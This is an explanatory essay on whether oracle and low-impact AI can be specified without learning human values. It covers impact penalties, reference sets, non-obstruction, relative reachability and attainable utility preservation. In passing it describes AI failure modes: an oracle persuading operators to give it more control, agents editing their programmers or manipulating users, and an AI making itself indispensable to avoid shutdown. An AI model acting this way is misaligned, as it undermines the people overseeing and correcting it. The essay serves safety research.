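# Can oracle or low-impact AI be specified without learning detailed human values?

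## Oracles, low-impact agents and the problem of specifying values

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions, and a low-impact agent is one designed to do its task while changing little else in the world. Both have been proposed because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, or how to teach it to a machine reliably, and a very capable system that pursued a faulty version could do enormous harm. If a system does very little, its designers may not need to specify much of what people care about. But any action changes a vast number of things, so somebody has to decide which changes matter before an action's impact can be called small.

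### How a harmless goal becomes a dangerous one

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from three ordinary goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system with one of these goals does roughly what its owner had in mind. It improves a production line, sorts messages, or looks for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system has more options, and some achieve the goal more fully. Taking control of the Earth's resources yields more paperclips than tuning a factory does. Shutting down the internet stops the spam. Killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body leaves no cancer. Each of these plans satisfies the goal as stated, because nothing in the goal counts against wrecking everything else.

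Designers could try to repair the goal by adding what it leaves out. "Make paperclips, and don't kill anyone" rules out some plans, but a capable system can find other harmful ones, so the designers also ban imprisoning people, then making them unhappy, then reducing their liberty. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that the list must grow with the system's power, because a more powerful system can affect more things. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, adds that such a list is a blacklist. It permits whatever it doesn't mention, so it is weakest when the system gains an ability the designers never considered.

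The pessimism about lists rests on a thesis, stated in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, that the things we care about don't reduce to one simple rule, or even a few. If that is right, no short list will be enough. Some doubt the thesis, suspecting that much of the apparent complexity is habit that people would discard after enough reflection. Even they should probably be nervous about a list that has to be complete before anyone switches the system on.

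### Utility functions and full value learning

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. A system with a utility function can in principle compare any two plans by estimating how likely each outcome is under each plan, calculating the average number to expect from each, and choosing the plan with the higher average. Alignment researchers often model a person's or group's value system, meaning all their preferences and moral views, as a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites critics who have questioned this kind of assumption since 2018.

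Full value learning means learning human preferences well enough that a system could safely optimise the world for them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calls this "ambitious" value learning in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). The system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The function has to capture what people care about without their mistakes, so that a more capable optimiser can make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them. Shah doubts that anyone could write such a function by hand, since even small errors can lead to bad results. The hope is that a system could learn it from data.

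Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know how rational someone is cannot work out what the person wants from their behaviour alone. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Her moves are the same either way and, as the title indicates, preferring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true. A person may also have no fixed values to learn. In the discussion under Shah's essay, two participants agreed that a person's considered life goals could depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they heard.

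So full value learning is a demanding standard, and the appeal of restricted designs lies mostly in avoiding it.

### The two restricted designs

Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a sufficiently knowledgeable one could plausibly trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control. An oracle's designers therefore also have to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, although those effects come through a narrower channel.

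For the low-impact agent there is a general formula. Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the objective

U = u − μR

in which u is an ordinary utility function for the task (paperclips made, spam caught), R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected U. Any formula that scores how much an action changes the world, for use as a penalty like R, is an impact measure.

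Armstrong and Levinstein require u to be bounded, meaning that it has a maximum, so that no amount of task success can offset a large penalty. As an invented example, let μ be 1 and let u count paperclips without limit. A plan that turns a continent into a foundry might produce a trillion paperclips at an impact score of a million. The penalty barely reduces the plan's score, so the agent prefers it to a modest plan. Now cap u at 1, which the agent reaches with a hundred paperclips. The foundry plan scores 1 minus a million, while a plan that bends a hundred pieces of wire into paperclips at an impact of 0.01 scores 0.99. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the agent to be able to get close to the cap fairly easily, presumably so that it never needs drastic measures to gain the last bit of u.

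An impact penalty needs a baseline, the situation against which the agent's impact is measured. In this proposal, the baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. To make that world a real possibility, the activation signal travels down a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The agent compares its forecast of the world given X, the event that the signal arrives, with its forecast given ¬X, the event that it fails, and the penalty R measures the difference. The designers can make the chance of failure as small as they like, because a forecast conditional on ¬X doesn't depend on how probable ¬X is. One problem is that if the signal failed, the engineers would probably just try again, and the "never switched on" world would soon contain a running AI.

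Arbital's baseline is the result of a "null action", in which the AI does nothing. The article also shows that an agent can reduce its measured distance from the baseline in horrifying ways. An agent asked to cure cancer with minimal impact might do so and then keep annual deaths at the number there would otherwise have been. It might also edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.

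Setting μ is also difficult. One could start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, and lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing for a million steps, and that the next step might skip the range of μ that makes it useful and lead to dangerous behaviour. There may be no useful range at all, since news that the AI had done anything at all could influence economic policy or the future of AI research.

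### "Important" as a value-laden word

The hardest part is R. Everything anyone does changes everything in its future, if only by shifting particles slightly, and the differences compound. Armstrong and Levinstein say they really want "no important impact". It matters little if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a lot if the AI escapes and eliminates all humans. Even the visible size of a consequence is an unreliable guide to its importance. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election. Partly as a result, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want this to count as high impact, because any number of trifles could have swung an election that close.

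The concept of an "important side effect" is value-laden, in that nobody can apply it reliably without a lot of information about what humans care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a medical example. Suppose an AI cures a patient's cancer and the cure raises her level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%. That probably isn't very important. If the cure instead raises her serotonin by 5% and her emotional state changes significantly, most people would call that quite important. An AI with an excellent model of human biology could predict both changes exactly without knowing that the second matters more, because the difference depends on what people care about.

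The opposite term is value-agnostic, said of a design or measure that uses no information about human preferences. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposals for R comes close. Take millions or billions of very varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V stand for one possible combination of values for all of them. Then define

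R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest difference, over all the combinations, that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one of them. Nobody has to care about Io. The facts serve as tripwires, on the theory that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. (This particular R can never exceed 1, so μ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh u.) The same paper also offers a measure that looks at a large set of utility functions and asks whether knowing that the AI is on makes much difference to any of them, and there the authors suggest filling the set with whatever humans might really care about. That version lets preferences back in.

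A value-agnostic impact measure appeals to designers who distrust value learning because it wouldn't fail for the same reasons. An impact penalty based on a learned model of human values is wrong wherever the model is wrong, which is exactly when designers would want the penalty to help. Arbital's article also expresses the hope, so far unconfirmed, that "fewer side effects" is a simpler idea than "fewer bad side effects".

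### Armstrong's claim

By 2019 Armstrong had come to doubt that a purely value-agnostic measure could work, including his own attempts. In his post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he claimed that restricted designs need some information about human preferences, but less than full value learning does.

For the first part he imagines a laboratory that announces a low-impact AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which. An AI that might start a nuclear war obviously isn't low-impact, but suppose a utility function awards +100 if no yellow light comes on in the room during a particular hour, and −10^(10^10) if one does. Under that function, the war is the low-impact outcome and the yellow light is the catastrophe.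 Armstrong agrees that this is a very stupid utility function, but it is a possible one, so a definition based on low impact under every utility function has to include it. Somebody must therefore choose a reference set, the collection of utility functions whose agreement defines low impact or safe behaviour, and the choice has to capture something of human values. Armstrong extends the point to corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown by their operators, and to some versions of oracles, since these designs also need a line between safe and dangerous behaviour. His intuition is that choosing the set is much harder than the rest of the problem, and he bases this mainly on his own many failures in the area.

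In the more hopeful second part, Armstrong says that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about what an oracle or a low-impact agent should do. For example, he says people of all political and cultural persuasions can agree that the agent should avoid breaking the vases and may ignore the air currents in the room. One reference set could then work for many rival moralities, and he concludes that finding it is "strictly easier" than defining a utility function fit to run the world. He uses the term "simplified preferences" for the part of human preferences that a restricted design needs.

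### Needing preferences, needing many, and acting on them

People who argue about this claim often confuse three separate questions. The first is whether a restricted design needs any preference information at all. The yellow light example is an argument that it does. A commenter under the post disagreed, comparing the example to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works for every conceivable problem but don't stop programmers from getting decent results. The commenter thought an AI that divides the world up sensibly would probably never treat hatred of yellow lights as a reasonable utility function. Armstrong replied that this was his point, because someone has to define "reasonable", at least to some extent. The commenter thought that informal reasoning about the definition could still justify confidence in a good outcome, though not one-in-a-billion confidence. Another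 reader rejected the framing, arguing that a penalty can protect people's ability to reach their goals without tracking the goals themselves. Armstrong seems to be right that a measure that treats every conceivable utility function alike can't distinguish the war from the yellow light. But excluding silly functions might require very little information, or information that an AI can learn from the structure of the world without studying human wishes.

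A design that needs some knowledge of human values might need only one line that excludes absurd utility functions, or it might need nearly everything a full value learner would have to know. Armstrong's appeal to agreement doesn't settle how much. If everyone agrees on what a low-impact agent should spare, designers don't have to choose between moralities, which makes their task easier, but what everyone agrees on could still be long to write down. Almost everyone can agree on which sentences of their language sound wrong, yet the full rules of a language fill thick books.

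Another question is whether the system must act on the information or only know it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post by Matthew Barnett, gives what he calls a rough caricature of the dispute. One side says that AI was supposed to have great difficulty with common sense, that large language models turned out to grasp it fairly easily, and that the pessimists at MIRI should change their minds. The pessimists reply that they always doubted whether anyone could get an AI to care about human values, not whether it could understand them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that disagrees with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, grants that a system can know what "harmlessness" means without being moved by it, but argues that such concepts are more likely to shape a system's motivations if it has them early in its development.

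The distinction matters for restricted designs because knowledge of human values affects the penalty in U = u − μR only if it is built into R. An agent might accurately report which side effects people would mind and still cause them if R measures something else. The knowledge can also stay with the operators. Arbital's article suggests that a reliable impact measure could list a plan's large effects in order of size for people to review before the plan is carried out. People would then judge which effects are bad, and the system would only need to identify reliably which ones are large.

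## What it means for value systems to agree

Armstrong's hope for simplified preferences rests on his belief that people with rival moralities want much the same things from an oracle or a low-impact agent. But value systems can agree about an AI's behaviour in several senses, which require different amounts of knowledge about human preferences. One sense requires no such knowledge, but it is useless.

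As before, X is the event that the signal switching on the AI arrives, and ¬X is the event that it fails. For any utility function u, define the gap as the difference that X makes to u's expected value, ignoring the sign:

gap(u) = |E(u | X) − E(u | ¬X)|

Four kinds of agreement come up in the debate:

- Universal agreement: the gap is small for every utility function that could possibly exist.
- Reference-set agreement: the gap is small for every function in a set that somebody has chosen.
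- Sampled agreement: somebody draws functions at random, and the gap is small for most of them, say 95%.
- Non-obstruction: for every function in a chosen set, a person who wanted what that function rewards would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off.

Under universal, reference-set and sampled agreement, a large gain counts as impact just as much as a large loss does. Non-obstruction forbids only losses, so a non-obstructive AI could still change the world enormously.

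### Armstrong and Levinstein's reference-set measure

Armstrong and Levinstein turn reference-set agreement into a penalty for their formula U = u − μR. In full, the penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S ∪ X) − E(u′ | S ∪ ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over every function u′ in the reference set 𝒰 and every selection S from a large collection of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. In words, R is the largest difference that learning "the AI was switched on" makes to the expected value of any function in the set, whatever else one already knows. The thought behind it is that the activation of a powerful AI would tell you far more about the future than an ordinary fact does. If the AI has a low impact, its activation shouldn't stand out.

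The facts in S matter because good and bad effects can cancel out on average. Suppose somebody will toss a coin tomorrow whether or not the AI exists, and the AI bets a village's harvest on it, double or nothing. The expected amount of grain is the same with the AI as without it, so a measure based only on the overall average would show no impact. But if S includes the fact that the coin lands heads, the expected amount given that fact is twice as large with the AI as without it.

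A footnote in the paper suggests how to fill 𝒰. The designers ask the AI, or another superintelligence, to choose a class of functions that probably contains the actual or potential utility functions of human beings, or something close to them. They then add various other functions in case the class has unforeseen weaknesses. Finally, they remove any function that depends directly on whether X happened, because it would show a large gap however well the AI behaved.

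This is demanding, because the superintelligence has to know the range of things people might care about, and the designers have to be able to trust its list. But it doesn't have to know which of the functions is right or how to weigh one person's against another's, as a full value learner would. Adding a function to the set can only raise R or leave it unchanged, because R is a maximum. A set that is too large therefore makes the agent overly cautious, while one that is too small leaves something unprotected.

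### Why agreement among all utility functions is empty

If extra functions only make the test stricter, the set of all utility functions might seem the safest choice. It would include whatever people care about, so nobody would have to learn anything about human preferences.

The functions in such a set need a common scale before their gaps can be compared. If u has a gap of 0.1, then a million times u has a gap of 100,000, although the two functions rank every plan identically. So we restrict every function to values from 0 to 1. The largest gap over all such functions then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of worlds, a standard quantity in probability theory that measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

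Suppose, for example, that there are four possible worlds. Their probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with the AI off and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) with it on. The function with the largest gap gives 1 to every world that the AI makes more likely and 0 to every world that it makes less likely. Its values for the two middle worlds don't matter, because their probabilities stay the same. If it gives 1 to the first world and 0 to the other three, its expected value is 0.5 with the AI on and 0.4 with it off, so the gap is 0.1. No function with values between 0 and 1 can have a larger gap, because only a tenth of the probability has moved, and the values of any two worlds differ by at most 1. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability gives the same answer: ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

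So far the measure looks sensible. The AI has shifted a tenth of the probability and gets a score of 0.1. But these four "worlds" are really four groups of worlds. An exact world settles every detail down to the last atom, including whether the signal got through the wire. As Armstrong and Levinstein note, any exact world must therefore have a probability of zero either given X or given ¬X. Split each of the four groups into its AI-on part and its AI-off part, and the probabilities become:

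| | 1, on | 1, off | 2, on | 2, off | 3, on | 3, off | 4, on | 4, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Given ¬X | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is now 1, the highest possible score. The function that produces this score equals 1 if the AI is on and 0 if it is off.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the AI does, so turning on a blue light and starting a nuclear war both score 1. If R equals 1 for every plan, then U = u − μR subtracts the same μ from every plan, their order doesn't change, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. If the designers instead use R as a limit and reject any plan that scores above 0.2, they reject every plan. No action has universal agreement, so universal agreement can't be used to distinguish good actions from terrible ones.

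Excluding the functions that depend directly on X doesn't fix this. Switching on the AI leaves particles in slightly different places, so some function assigns 1 to exactly those arrangements of particles that are possible only with the AI on, without referring to the AI. A different formula may not help either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to compare two probability distributions, is infinite here for the same reason: some events are certain under one distribution and impossible under the other. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying measures with an upper limit, but say it remains to be seen whether those would work. An upper limit alone is not enough, since total variation has one and every action reaches it.

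### Dividing the world into cells

One solution, which Armstrong and Levinstein call coarse-graining, is to divide the possible worlds into cells and treat all the worlds within a cell as equivalent. Two worlds are in the same cell if they agree on every variable in a long list. The list consists of the facts used earlier as tripwires, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the rotation of Io. A world with the AI and a world without it can now be in the same cell, so it makes sense again to ask whether the AI changes the cell's probability.

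The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the agent has to keep every cell near its expected behaviour at the same time. Each added variable should therefore make it harder to find a destructive plan that disturbs none of the cells. But an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value, so the method has to take effect before the AI makes any sweeping changes.

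The variables don't have to be well defined. The "closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but it would still help sort worlds into cells. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the agent works from its own forecasts. For the same reason, some accidental effects add almost nothing to R. If switching on the AI changes next month's weather in a way the AI can't foresee, its forecasts given X and given ¬X stay almost the same.

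Some variables have to stay off the list. The AI's own electricity consumption, for example, would immediately reveal whether it was on. The whole county's consumption could be on the list, provided that the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula sets R to the largest change in the probability of any single cell, so it can miss a large change spread over many cells. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 other cells. No cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001, while total variation over the same cells is 1. With billions of variables, many of them hard to predict, almost any particular combination is extremely improbable whatever the AI does, and a nuclear war might barely change R unless it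 made the future unusually predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could also work. Total variation over the cells would be one candidate, as long as the variables didn't pick up every trace of the AI's presence.

Coarse-graining amounts to choosing a reference set. Total variation over a set of cells is the largest gap among all functions (between 0 and 1) that give the same value to every world within a cell. This excludes any function that depends on something no variable records. For example, if no variable describes sand dunes, a function that depends only on the shape of one dune is excluded, even though nobody explicitly decided to exclude it.

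### The yellow light and the choice of set

Armstrong's yellow light example shows how much depends on who has a vote. Rescale his "very stupid" utility function to run from 0 to 1 and call it y, so that y is 1 without the light and 0 with it. Let h be a function that is 1 if there is no nuclear war and 0 if there is one. With the AI off there is no yellow light and, let us assume, no war, so both functions start at 1. The impact scores are then:

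| Reference set | Turning on the yellow light | Starting a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| y only | 1 | 0 |
| h only | 0 | 1 |
| y and h | 1 | 1 |

If the set contains only y, war is the low-impact choice, and if it contains only h, the yellow light is. If it contains both, war and the yellow light are equally unacceptable. Adding the values of somebody who hates green lights would make the green light unacceptable in the same way, and if the set contains every conceivable function, everything gets a score of 1.

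In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, a benevolent but extremely impatient utility function that gives much more weight to today than to tomorrow. It would give a very low score to an AI that failed to break out and improve the world immediately while people are dying in agony. This is a fair objection to the idea that one definition of safe behaviour could satisfy every possible value system. It has less force against Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, because their baseline is a world where the AI never comes on. Nobody improves that world immediately either, so the impatient function scores a quiet AI no lower than having no AI.

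The choice of set, or of cells, therefore carries the information. The formula for R is the same in every row of the table, and the verdict changes only because the functions do. In Armstrong's description of the same choice, somebody has to classify some descriptors of the world as important and others as unimportant, then decide what counts as a small change in an important one. He also warns that this choice can be hidden in a model's assumptions. A researcher who tests an agent in a simulated room with a vase but no air currents has already told the agent what matters by leaving out the air.

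### Why a random sample doesn't avoid the choice

Sampled agreement is less strict than unanimity. Suppose 99 functions in a sample are sensitive to nuclear war, one is sensitive to yellow lights, and the threshold is 95%. Changing a yellow light then passes the test, and starting a nuclear war fails it. No single function can veto an action, whether the function is silly or sensible, so anything that only a few of the functions protect is at risk.

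Designers who draw utility functions at random, instead of choosing a set, still have to decide what to draw them from, and the most obviously neutral option fails badly. Suppose a million exact worlds are equally likely with the AI on, and a different million are equally likely with it off. A utility function could be made by giving each world a random value between 0 and 1, independently of all the others. Its expected value would then be an average of a million random numbers, which is very close to 0.5 whether the AI is on or off. For more than 98% of such functions, the two expected values differ by less than 0.001. That would be true even if the AI-on worlds were all radioactive ruins, because the function assigns a value to each arrangement of atoms separately, regardless of what the ruined worlds have in common.

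At the level of exact worlds, then, universal agreement rejects every action and sampled agreement accepts nearly every action. To get anything useful out of a sample, the designers have to draw functions that treat similar worlds similarly, and then they have to say which worlds are similar. That is the problem of choosing cells again. (Some researchers have tested learning agents with random auxiliary goals, but those tests compare what the agent could achieve, not what will happen.)

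Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes two ways to represent conflicting objectives, which correspond roughly to unanimity and counting. The first is a partial order, in which the system may judge that A is better than B, that B is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. A set of functions gives a partial order if one option counts as better only when no function ranks it lower. The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings, so that the system might be 70% sure that A is better. Eckersley thinks the main difficulty with partial orders is deciding what to do when two options are incomparable, and his suggestions include asking for human supervision and doing nothing. Doing nothing is presumably more acceptable for a low-impact agent than for a system that runs a hospital.

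### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed non-obstruction in 2020 to explain why people would want a corrigible AI. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people pursuing that goal could do at least as well with the AI on as with it off.

In this test, people's behaviour changes with their goal. If the future were instead fixed once the AI came on, anything that raised the expected value of a utility function u would lower that of its opposite, 1 − u, by the same amount. If the set also contained the opposite of each of its members, the AI could avoid making any goal worse off only by leaving the expected value of every goal unchanged. Non-obstruction avoids this problem because a person with the opposite goal would act differently. For example, if an AI sharpens the plough of a farmer who will plant either wheat or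 barley, she gets more of whichever crop she wants. The AI obstructs neither goal, even though the two compete for the same field.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made the idea precise for an AI that a person can ask to shut down. They list possible human utility functions and pair each one with how the person would behave if she had it. An AI's policy is non-obstructive if, for every pair on the list, the person's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI had shut down. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare with an AI that was never turned on.

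Their main example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the wrong thing and then does the opposite of what the user asks. As a result, it shuts down whenever that would be better for the user, and it causes no loss under the user's actual values. But if the user had simply wanted the chatbot to do as it was told, the expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A system can serve one utility function well and still fail this test, because the test also covers values that the user might have had.

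Carey and Everitt then use two properties to characterise when an AI passes. An AI is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person always asks for a shutdown when, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse for her. They prove that a policy has both properties exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change of values and behaviour that preserves the person's vigilance. In the harder half of the proof, they take a policy that is sometimes disobedient or sometimes lets vigilance lapse, and construct values under which that failure makes the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount.

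This agreement test covers an enormous range of utility functions and isn't empty. The designers don't have to pick out the right values in advance, because the person supplies the information later by asking or not asking for a shutdown. How much the designers still need to know depends on the property. Carey and Everitt say that obedience isn't value-laden, although it requires the AI to understand what shutting down means, which can be complicated if the AI runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents. Vigilance is value-laden, because its definition contains the person's true utility function. To check directly that an AI ensures vigilance, the designers would need that function, and if they had it, they could just build an AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt hope that other methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, can get close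 enough without it. They also expect some existing methods to fall short, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

The theorem also leaves a loophole in which an AI could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster, and keeping it on would then be better than shutting it down for almost any goal. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with another value-laden requirement, called caution, under which shutting the AI down must never leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility.

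A more ordinary problem with non-obstruction is that an AI fails if it sets back any one goal in the set, even slightly, and even if it could help with a thousand others. The designers could allow a small margin of loss, but they would then have to decide how large a loss counts as small, and for whom.

### Whether the information has to be about people

Armstrong says that the definition of the reference set has to capture something of human values. The yellow light example proves only that designers need some restriction, which can be about physics rather than values.

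A nuclear war disturbs air pressure, night-time brightness, electricity consumption and a great many other variables, while a yellow light that shines in one room for an hour disturbs hardly any. A formula that adds up changes across a suitable set of cells would distinguish the two without any information about what people want. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals might do so too. They imagine an ideal forecaster who is given a random fraction of all the facts about the world some 50 years later. R is the smallest fraction at which the forecaster can expect the evidence to favour "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" by more than ten to one. A few random facts would be enough to reveal a nuclear war, but it would probably take nearly all of them to reveal an hour of yellow light. Because R rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, it would have to be inverted to work as a penalty.

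Physical restrictions are much less convincing for harms that are physically small. If one AI digs a large, harmless hole in a desert and another quietly poisons the hermit who lives nearby, the hole moves more matter and might well leave more traces after 50 years. Nearly everyone would say that the poisoning matters more, but a measure built only from physics would not necessarily rank it higher. The designers could add "the number of people alive" to the list of variables, which would supply a little information about what humans care about. A later dispute over whether an agent may kick over a bucket of water raises the same problem with an even smaller harm.

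The yellow light example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Armstrong draws from it. Designers may be able to rule out catastrophes without knowing anything about human preferences beyond what they need to choose sensible physical variables, but they almost certainly need to know more to rule out ordinary harms.

### No-free-lunch theorems and natural concepts

Rohin Shah, in a comment, compared Armstrong's argument to the no-free-lunch theorems. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* explains that, averaged over all possible learning tasks, every learning algorithm does equally well, so an algorithm that predicts some sequences better than chance must do worse on others. The theorems hold only for the complete set of theoretically possible sequences, most of which nobody has to predict, so some people are wrong to conclude from them that general intelligence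 is impossible.

Universal agreement closely resembles the no-free-lunch theorems. Taking the maximum over all utility functions makes every action look equally bad, much as averaging over all tasks makes every algorithm look equally good. Shah argued that such theorems often don't matter in practice, and Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* applies this point to problems with no known fast general method. Real instances of these problems often have regularities that make them far easier than the worst case, and if they don't, a good approximation may be enough.

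Shah guessed that he and Armstrong disagreed because he was thinking of "natural" things that agents might want, while Armstrong was considering all possible utility functions. Shah expected an AI's own concepts to exclude the yellow light function. He was less optimistic about impact measures and had a similar objection to them, that they either fail to prevent catastrophes or never let the AI do anything useful, but he wouldn't have applied that objection to corrigibility.

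Armstrong replied that his judgement came mostly from trying to make impact measures, corrigibility and related ideas work, and running into similar problems each time. He said his counterexamples were formal because the proposals he was answering were often formal. He still wanted a definition of a "reasonable" utility function. Shah still thought informal reasoning could do without one, since the ideas about corrigibility he had in mind weren't formal.

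Both of them seem to be partly right. Universal agreement is empty, but that is no reason to give up on low impact, just as the no-free-lunch theorems are no reason to give up on machine learning. Any success a design has will therefore come from the restriction. It is still disputed whether a capable AI's own concepts would supply a good enough restriction without anyone writing it down.

There is some evidence that they might not. In their 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that learns what low impact means in situations where ¬X holds, and then applies the idea when X holds. The concept "nothing happens if ¬X, and a nuclear war starts if X" would fit everything the AI had learned. It looks artificial, and they would like to rule it out, but they found no easy way to tell such concepts from natural ones. They compare the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle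 about "grue", a word for things that are green if somebody examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. People still learn "green" without a formal rule that excludes "grue", which gives Shah's view some support.

Values may be harder than colours, however. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* argues that the assumptions programmers make about other people's preferences don't form a natural category. "Dog" is a somewhat ambiguous concept, and "human preferences" is more ambiguous. If so, an AI might form a good concept of a dog, or a war, well before it formed one of what people would mind losing.

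The comparison with no-free-lunch theorems also leaves out a difference between prediction and preference. A learner with a bad idea of which patterns are natural makes wrong predictions, and it can use those errors to improve. An agent with the yellow light function in its reference set could predict the behaviour of every lamp in the building perfectly without ever observing evidence that the function should be removed. It would have to learn that from people, or from designers who had already decided to exclude the function.

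## Measuring impact by what remains achievable

Silly utility functions ruin a reference set when a single one can veto every action, but they might do much less harm under a different kind of measure that researchers developed in 2018 and 2019. It compares what the agent could still bring about after acting with what it could have brought about after doing nothing, rather than comparing how the future turns out with and without the AI. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work from DeepMind's safety researchers, suggests that guaranteeing an agent learns the right goal may be difficult, but keeping it able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible and could lead to "a minimalistic form of value alignment".

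### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from a flaw in a simple measure that penalises an agent for making it impossible to return to the baseline. Breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so the agent gets the maximum penalty and can break another 99 vases without further penalty.

Relative reachability measures how much of the world the agent has put out of reach. A state is a complete description of the agent's environment, such as the position of every object in a gridworld (a small simulated room made of square cells). Let reach(x → y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, less than 1 if it needs some steps to get there from x, and 0 if it can never get there. Then

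d = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′ → y) − reach(s → y), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states y. If we ignore travel time, an agent that could reach 80 of 100 states from the baseline, and can now reach only 60 of those, has d = 0.2.

In one of their gridworlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. The longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither push is fully reversible, so the simple measure penalises both equally and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalises the corner push more because it makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable.

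The baseline matters just as much. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. An agent whose baseline is the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because a person eating it would be an irreversible change. The agent leaves the dish alone if the baseline is instead what would have happened had it never acted. But if the belt carries a vase that is about to fall off, an agent with this inaction baseline rescues the vase for a reward, then puts it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. After the rescue, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

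These experiments still relied on human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average on a performance score that was hidden from the agent and represented the designers' true preferences. Their measure also depends on what a state records. Suppose a state records only whether a vase is whole and whether the back of a cupboard has a scratch. At the start the agent could bring about all four combinations. Breaking the vase would leave two, as would scratching the cupboard, so d is 0.5 either way. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people often value some states much more than others, and they suggest adding weights learned from human feedback. They also say that the exact measure, which needs the reachability of every state from every other, is intractable outside gridworlds.

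### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact using goals instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designers supply a reward function R for the task and a set of auxiliary goals, which are other reward functions that the agent uses only to measure its impact.

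For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns a number Qᵢ(s, a). This is how much reward for goal i it could collect if it took action a in situation s and from then on pursued goal i as well as it could. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ just below 1. The agent then compares the action with ∅, the action of doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

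Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

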